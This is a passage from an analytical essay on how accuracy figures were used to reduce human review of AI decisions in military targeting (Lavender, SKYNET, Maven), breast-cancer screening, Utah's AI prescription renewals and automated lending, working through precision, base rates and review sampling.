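The clearest reported case of an accuracy figure ending human review comes from Gaza. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, describes a program the Israeli army used to identify suspected fighters after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

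According to these officers, Lavender learned what known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. In earlier wars, the army had targeted people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever their rank, which left far too many people to investigate one at a time.

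For about two weeks, Lavender was only an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. In response, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone.

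Some officers defended this. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another thought that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. The number of sources varies among the main claims, and the Israeli military disputes them.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
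|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | No such kill list exists |
| Officers could adopt the lists after a sample proved 90% correct | Unnamed sources, number not given | Analysts must verify each target independently |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, to check that it was a man | B. | Analysts must verify each target independently |
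| On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores | B. | The army has no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist |
| The army could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior target | Two officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The military replied most fully in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack.

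The accounts may conflict partly because the statement mostly describes what the army's directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The denial that any such predictive system exists is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The lecturer described a machine that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, with a threshold for attack, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

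*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The Guardian published a similar account, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared its interviews with the newspaper, so the Guardian's account isn't independent confirmation.

The officers also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war. The 37,000 figure counts the people the system marked, and it is unknown how many of them the army attacked.

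### What the 90% could mean

The staff checked people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90% is an estimate of precision. If it held for the whole list, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 errors. With a sample of 400, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800 errors.

Someone who hears "90% accurate" may instead take it to mean 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity: the system flags 90% of fighters and leaves 90% of civilians unflagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of Gaza's 1.1 million adults were fighters, a base rate of 2.7%. The system would flag 27,000 fighters and 107,000 civilians, so only about one flagged person in five would be a fighter. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies specificity.

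| Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27,000 | 107,000 | 20% |
| 99% | 27,000 | 10,700 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 27,000 | 1,070 | 96% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, more than a quarter of the people on the resulting list would be civilians. To reach 90% precision, the system would have to correctly clear about 99.7% of civilians.

The reported list of 37,000 names is much shorter than the 134,000 in the first row, which is another reason to read the 90% as precision. But with 90% precision, the list would contain 33,300 fighters, more than the 30,000 in the example. If Gaza had only 30,000 fighters, the list would include at least 7,000 other people and be at most 81% correct. The 90% can therefore describe the full list only if the armed groups had at least 33,300 members, or if the checkers counted some people who weren't fighters as correct.

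The officers' accounts make the second possibility plausible. The check reportedly tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police and rescue workers. One source complained that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. B. said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the machine began to select police officers and civil defence staff. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification.

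Like Meta's checks of removed posts, the sample couldn't show how much the system had missed. The staff who checked it also couldn't be certain who was a fighter. If they relied on the same phone records as the machine, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

### SKYNET

The base rate matters even more when targets are rarer. Slides leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden describe SKYNET, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone records for terrorists' couriers. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the program used the records of about 55 million people. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flagged, was 0.008% in some tests and 0.18% in others. Across 55 million people, those rates would produce about 4,400 and 99,000 false alarms.

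Best Practice AI's *The US National Security Agency achieves false positive rate of 0.008%* adds that SKYNET missed half of the real couriers at the lower false positive rate. Nobody outside the agency can check how many couriers there were, but if there were 1,000, SKYNET would have flagged 500 of them and 4,400 innocent people, so about one flag in ten would have been right. At the higher rate, with the same number of couriers found, about one flag in 200 would have been right.

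One person it flagged was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who meets militants can have much the same pattern of calls and travel as a courier.

Even the published error rates may have been too low. The data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the NSA for testing the program on records also used to train it. In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, Ball calls the resulting assessment "ridiculously optimistic", because a model can do well on the cases it was trained on and much worse on new ones.

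Others thought the critics had overstated their case. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed the press accounts of SKYNET. The slides presented preliminary results, and nobody has shown publicly that the NSA sent the program's output directly to a kill list.

SKYNET's numbers would be impressive for a tool that only suggested leads, but the value of such a tool depends almost entirely on the review that follows. In the example, the chance of being a courier is one in 55,000 for a person picked at random and one in ten for a flagged person. Investigators could look into the 4,900 flagged people but not the whole population of 55 million. If an army attacked all 4,900 without investigating them, it would kill about nine innocent people for each courier.

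### Lowering the threshold

Lavender gave people scores, so someone had to set the threshold at which a person became a target. B. described constant pressure from above to produce more targets. On days when the army ran short of targets, it lowered the threshold, and the list grew. The table shows the effect this could have, using invented numbers that again assume 30,000 fighters.

| Score | People in this group | Fighters among them | Precision in this group | Precision of the list down to this score |
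|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 80–89 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 68% |
| 70–79 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 49% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 doubles the number of fighters on the list, from 9,000 to 18,000, but raises the number of people on it by mistake from 1,000 to 19,000. Overall precision is then 49%, and it is even lower among the latest additions in the lowest-scoring group, where four out of five people are civilians.

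If the army had drawn its sample when the threshold was 90, the staff would have correctly found that 90% of those people were fighters. Once officers lowered the threshold, that figure would no longer describe the list, even though the software hadn't changed. +972 doesn't report the threshold at the time of the real check, so readers can't tell which version of the list the result describes.

A fresh sample would solve much of this problem, especially one drawn from the newly added names. If an analyst needs an hour to examine one person properly, 40 analysts could check 400 names in ten hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could give each of the 37,000 people on the list an hour in 37 days. An army at war may not want to wait that long, since fighters move and intelligence goes out of date. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name, however, could approve the whole list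 in about 206 hours.

The short check that B. described could catch only one kind of error. A woman's voice on the phone suggested that the machine had found the wrong person, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. But the check couldn't catch cases where a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and B. said these made up most of Lavender's mistakes.

### Correct identification and lawful attack

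Even a correct identification settles only one of the questions an attacker has to answer. According to the Israeli military's statement, a lawful target must belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. Commanders must then weigh the likely harm to civilians and know where the person is when the bomb falls.

+972 Magazine reports that the army often attacked suspected militants at home, at night, with their families present. Separate software, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked people and alerted officers when they seemed to have entered the house. On several occasions, officers did not check in real time and the bomb hit when the target wasn't there. These errors add to those in identification. If 90% of identifications and 90% of locations were right, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, the target would be an actual militant who was at home in only 81%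 of strikes.

Strikes can also kill a very large number of civilians even when precision is high. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, 90% of its identifications are right, and each strike kills the target and five relatives. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 510 civilians. With perfect identification, the army would avoid the ten mistaken strikes and spare 60 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 450 civilians. Most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb people at home, and the accuracy figure has no bearing on that decision.

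The number of civilian deaths permitted for each junior target also changed, according to B., falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again. The military denies making such assessments by category. If the officers are right, the army replaced a judgement about each household with a number fixed in advance. The software for estimating how many civilians were in a house was also inaccurate, according to +972 Magazine.

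In 2019, American special forces in Syria raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts that AI from the Pentagon's Project Maven spotted a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The men inside were civilians, farm labourers on their way home. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. A test of vehicle detection would still have counted this as a success, because the software had correctly detected a vehicle.

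The choice of threshold also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Leaving a fighter alone can cost lives, but the army may get another chance to act. Killing a civilian by mistake is permanent. Suppose the mistaken killing does *k* times as much harm as leaving a fighter alone, and *p* is the probability that the person is a fighter. Attacking is the less harmful choice only when

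*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

An army that attacks someone with a 90% chance of being a fighter is treating killing a civilian as at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. If it is 100 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 99%. For the lowest group in the invented table, where *p* is 20%, an attack makes sense only if killing a civilian is less than a quarter as bad. Few people would defend that ratio, but an officer who lowers a threshold to meet a quota can adopt it without stating it.

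The formula leaves out bystanders, and the laws of war don't let commanders choose any ratio they like. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither Israel nor the United States has ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they could lead to breaches of the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. People who think only a human may decide to kill would object even if the data were perfect.

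### Maven and the Minab school

The American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI marks possible targets in a video feed with a yellow box. A user can select one of these targets, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same system. Human analysts are still responsible for validating the AI's labels.

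The public case for Maven is mainly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance.

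None of these figures is an error rate. If an army strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrongful strikes the same. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are certain. He adds that a design flaw can do outsized damage when so much of the analysis passes through one system.

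On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports give slightly different numbers. Several media outlets have cited American officials confirming US involvement. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

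The explanations for the strike come from officials describing an unpublished investigation. *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), summarises American reporting from September. The target had been listed as a military facility years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) adds that the review reportedly blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

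Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That is a reasonable limit on what a software supplier can promise. The danger, if the officials are right, is that staff expected the software to notice an outdated record when the supplier did not consider that its job.

The failure alleged in these reports was an old record that nobody corrected, and an image recognition test would not have detected it. Nothing in the reports suggests that an AI mistook an image of the school for a barracks, so "AI bombed a school" goes beyond the evidence. But if the reports are accurate, trust in the system weakened the human check that might have caught the mistake.

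Pressure for more targets may return as a war goes on. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. There is no public evidence that American forces then relaxed their standards, but B. said a shortage of targets in Gaza was the reason for lowering Lavender's threshold.

### Can targeting software reduce civilian harm?

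Supporters of these tools can point to how people have performed without them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had so much drone footage that some of it went unwatched. A machine that searched all of it could find fighters whom people had missed, but it could also find children in a courtyard.

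Minab gives some support to this argument. Changes to the site had been visible in commercial satellite images for years. Software that compared old target records with recent images could have flagged those changes, and unlike a tired analyst, it could have checked every target on the list. Such a tool would add a reason to hold fire without being able to order a strike.

There is also evidence that AI benefits soldiers. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who said that AI had cut the time it took to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A late warning is useless to a pilot, so having a human check each one could lead to deaths. Brennan still thinks that analysts who choose targets must know when to question the AI's output.

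Evidence that the tools protect civilians is much weaker. The Israeli military says that the Gospel, which selects buildings as targets, has reduced civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call this unproven. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but concludes that Israel seems to have used it more for speed than accuracy. Shabibi examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the military keeps secret how many strikes it assisted, so the rise may have had other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

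Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The company also says a person stays in the loop. Its British defence head told Janes, a defence intelligence firm, in May 2026 that the system could adapt to a military's requirements. How much a person has to check before a strike therefore depends largely on the customer.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can spread such errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without those checks, an army can't tell whether its tools have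 made strikes more accurate. The checks are hard to do in a war because investigators may not be able to reach the site and the dead can't dispute what the army says about them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, the Pentagon should have to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened, which no American rule currently requires.

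## Evidence gathered while doctors were still checking

Hospitals can check an AI's decisions more reliably than an army at war can. A biopsy shows whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, and cancer registries record many of the tumours that screening missed. Medicine therefore has some of the best evidence for letting software decide alone. But most of that evidence comes from studies in which doctors still read the scans or approved the prescriptions, so the good results are partly due to the doctors.

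### Who read the mammograms

Breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority are normal. Three large European studies have tested whether AI could find more cancers or reduce the amount of reading, and the radiologists had a different role in each.

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. Software from the Berlin company Vara marked some scans as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Slightly fewer women were recalled for more tests with the AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The radiologists chose when to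 use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments did not remove.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reported the rate of interval cancers, which are tumours found between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Interval cancers matter because a programme can raise its detection rate just by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have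 hurt anyone.

The Córdoba trial in Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further. Researchers put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists independently read each scan without AI. In the other, the AI classified low-risk scans as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

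The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls, which cause women anxiety and lead to further tests, by 14.8%. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be and still count as acceptable. The AI procedure did not meet that standard for recalls.

| Study | Who read the scans that the AI rated low-risk | Who read the others | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
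|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| MASAI | One radiologist | One radiologist, or two for the highest scores | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Córdoba, AI procedure | Nobody | Two radiologists | 7.3 and 6.3 |

PRAIM and MASAI are good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but at least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the studies are weak evidence for removing radiologists altogether. A programme could reasonably cite MASAI for dropping the second reader in most cases. Dropping the only remaining reader is a bigger step, because nobody would then see what the AI had missed.

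Córdoba did test that step. But a scan that the AI clears can't add a detected cancer or a recall, only a missed cancer, so the extra detections and recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the AI's help. Both also rose only with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional scan, they stayed about the same, while the workload fell by about as much as it did with digital mammograms.

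### What the parallel readers could see

The detection rates imply that standard reading in Córdoba found about 197 cancers and the AI procedure about 227, a net gain of 30. The AI procedure could have found 32 cancers that the standard readers missed and missed 2 that they found, or it could have found 50 and missed 20. The detection rate would be the same, but the second result would be much worse for the women whom the AI cleared.

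The researchers could tell these possibilities apart because radiologists had also read every scan in the standard way, but a clinic that used only the AI procedure could not. A woman whose cancer the AI missed would go home with an all-clear, and the clinic would learn of the mistake only if the tumour caused symptoms or turned up at her next screening.

Radiologists miss cancers too, which is the best argument for letting the AI clear some scans. In MASAI, standard double reading caught only 73.8% of the cancers found by the end of follow-up. If the Córdoba trial measured workload in readings, the AI cleared about 19,900 women. If 4 of them had cancer and two radiologists would have spotted 3, double-reading all the cleared scans would take more than 13,000 readings per cancer found. A programme short of radiologists could almost certainly save more lives by using their time elsewhere.

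Clearing the easy scans also makes cancer more common among the rest, which may help radiologists notice it. With the AI procedure, radiologists found cancer in about one in 50 of the women whose scans they read, compared with one in 160 under standard reading.

This defence depends on how many cancers the cleared scans contain. If there were 40 instead of 4, few programmes would accept it.

### Why almost every all-clear is right

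The usual measure of the safety of cleared scans is the negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are correct. It is nearly always high when so few women have cancer. Suppose a programme screens 30,000 women, 210 of whom have cancer, and the AI clears 20,000 of the 30,000.

| Women with cancer among the 20,000 cleared | Negative predictive value | Share of all 210 cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
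| 140 (the AI clears women at random) | 99.3% | 67% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 19% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 2% |

A system that picked women to send home at random would be right about 99.3% of them, but it would send home two thirds of those with cancer. Between the second row and the last, missed cancers fall by nine tenths, while the negative predictive value rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. The last column is far more useful for deciding whether to trust the system, but its figures are harder to obtain because someone has to find the missed cancers first.

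An audit sample would find few of the missed cancers. If 20 of the 20,000 cleared women have cancer, a random sample of 1,000 of their scans will contain one cancer on average, and the radiologist who checks the sample may miss it.

### Vara's certification

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced that it had received European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says it is the first breast-screening AI with this permission. The permission covers only scans the software classifies as clearly normal, and all others must go to a radiologist. TechRepublic presents PRAIM as part of the work that led to the certification.

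PRAIM's higher detection rate is poor support for leaving scans unread when the AI marks them as normal, because radiologists in the study read every scan. The study is still useful because researchers could count the cancers that radiologists found in scans the AI had marked as normal. A clinic that stops reading those scans can no longer make that count.

Vara will instead monitor each site for changes in equipment, detection and recalls, and its software can return all scans to radiologists if the figures leave set limits. Monitoring sites separately makes sense because a model can do much worse in a new hospital than in its maker's tests, as Epic's sepsis model did. This monitoring should quickly reveal a faulty scanner, but it might not reveal a modest rise in missed cancers. A site that screens 20,000 women a year at PRAIM's rate would find about 134 cancers, and chance alone would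 often move that total by ten or more, so ten extra misses would look like normal variation. Interval cancers would be a better warning, but they take a year or two to appear.

### An agreement figure from a different task

Utah's prescription pilot began with much weaker evidence. Doctronic, which runs an AI health chatbot, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025 and launched the service in January. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials call the pilot the first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

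A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 drugs and may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

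Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or chat. Both of the company's founders helped write the study. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%.

In at least 91 of the 500 visits, then, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness but still had matching plans. This would often be harmless, since a doctor may treat two viral infections the same way, but it suggests that the study's standard for matching plans was generous. The clinicians weren't always right either, and experts who reviewed the visits with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

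Even if the 99.2% figure had been measured strictly, it would have applied to urgent care, not prescription renewals. An urgent-care clinician decides what to do about a new complaint. A doctor renewing a blood pressure drug has to decide whether it still suits a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed since the last visit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), discussing access to medical records rather than Doctronic's study, similarly warned against treating emergency prescribing and long-term renewals as interchangeable. Older records matter most in long-term care, but the pilot relied mainly on a list of dispensed drugs, which may still show a drug as active after a hospital stopped it last month.

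The figure lost its context as people repeated it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Commerce said Doctronic's *prescription recommendations* matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. A reader would naturally assume from that wording that someone had tested renewals.

The state still had reasons to go ahead. Its memo points out that human renewals are often cursory, done by a covering doctor working through a queue of requests, and that pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions from dispensing records alone. It also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Someone who can't get an appointment may go without the drug if the AI can't renew it. These are good reasons to run a trial, but they aren't evidence of how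 often the AI is wrong.

### The contract's three phases

Press accounts of the phases differ. Part 3C of the proposal sets them out as follows.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system |

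Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would be far less review than in the contract, which has every renewal reviewed.

The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves on separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the roughly nine classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will check more than 2,000 renewals in advance. The change also prevents the company from using a good record with allergy pills to end prior review of blood thinners.

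The contract requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for either. Under the state's general guidance, a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before doctors reduce their oversight, and a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. For Doctronic, officials decide whether to approve the move to phase two. Even with a fixed pass mark, 250 cases would be too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

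### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% too cautious.

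The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. It assumes that the doctor would have renewed the prescription whenever the AI was too cautious.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 91% is a precision figure, covering only the renewals that the AI recommended. Across all 1,000 requests, the AI and the doctor agreed on 848, or 85%. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors 74% of the time. The AI clearly did better than that, but by less than a reader might expect from the 91%. It also held back only three quarters (193) of the 258 requests that the first doctor thought needed more information.

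A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited that figure when it called the results "very reasonable".

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because second doctors didn't recheck the renewals that the first doctor had approved. If they had, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. A fair reading of the 97% is that two doctors in a row thought 3% of the renewals looked premature. That is still useful to know, and more worrying than the 9% on which opinions differed.

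The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This counts in the AI's favour, because doctors differ and no system could agree with all of them. The state also found that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company. The state has started an independent evaluation.

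### When doctors supply the right answer

In breast screening, a biopsy or a later tumour can show that both the AI and the radiologist were wrong. Utah's first results include no such check. The doctor's opinion counts as the correct answer, so the results can measure only how often the AI agreed with the doctor.

Suppose a doctor makes the right decision in 95% of cases, and the AI agrees with the doctor 95% of the time. If they disagree only on cases the doctor got wrong, the AI is always right, but if they disagree only on cases the doctor got right, the AI is right just 90% of the time. The same agreement rate is therefore consistent with an AI that makes no mistakes and with one that makes twice as many as the doctor.

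The doctors in Utah also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the doctor wouldn't know about it either and might well make the same mistake, which the report would count as a success. Reviewers who know the AI's recommendation may also lean towards it, as the radiologists who read mammograms did. A slower but much better test would be to have some doctors interview the patient themselves and decide before they see the AI's answer.

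People outside the company found problems that an agreement rate would not reveal, since a reviewer could agree with every renewal without questioning the rules it was made under. The state's memo describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the same memo proposed requiring recent laboratory results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, all of which were on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the state has since done so.

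### The board's objection and the state's answer

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

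The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks.

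This answer works for phase one but not for the later phases, which remove the review it relies on. The pilot's safety record has the same limitation. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had found weaknesses by attacking the system. Patients in those months had both the AI and a doctor, so their safety is evidence about the two together.

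At the reported disagreement rate, the first doctor would want more information on about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommends. In phase one, the doctor can ask for it before the patient gets the drug, and in phase two, only afterwards. In phase three, a sample of 5–10% would include about 5 to 9 of the 90, and the rest would go ahead without a doctor seeing them. Most would probably do no harm, since the state found the disagreements mild, but about 30 of the 90 would be the kind of renewal that two doctors had doubted.

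The system may also change before it works alone. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests now that doctors had found some escalations too cautious. If it approved all 87 of the overcautious escalations in the table, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But it could not pick out exactly those 87, and would approve some of the other 193 escalations too. The 91% agreement rate was measured on the more cautious version. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

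The company also hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes major changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first faced. Figures from renewals could help to justify the next use, just as figures from urgent care helped to justify renewals.

Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, with doctors approving every renewal. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the state.

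Utah has authorised an AI to write initial prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla Health's app offers creams and other topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI issues them. For the next 500 patients, doctors review prescriptions daily after they are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample.

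The state acknowledges that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one, yet doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance after fewer patients than in Doctronic's original contract. The low risk of the treatments may justify that, and the system can choose only from options the company fixed beforehand. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but two doctors choosing independently from a short list of similar creams might also agree most of the time. Treating another condition as acne would be the more serious mistake, and the agreement rate could stay above 96% even if the AI missed most of the cases that were not acne.

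## Credit decisions whose errors are never observed

A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid may never discover the mistake, because there is no loan to repay. In cancer screening, by comparison, a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. Lenders therefore learn about only one kind of mistake, the bad loan, yet some use the record of the loans they made to argue that their models can decide alone.

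### Upstart's case for automation

Upstart is an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 91% of the loans on its platform that year were fully automated, with no human involvement by Upstart, up from about 70% in December 2020. The company says it could involve fewer people partly because its models had become more accurate at verifying applicants' details and detecting fraud. At least some of the work they replaced was therefore checking identities and incomes, not judging who would repay.

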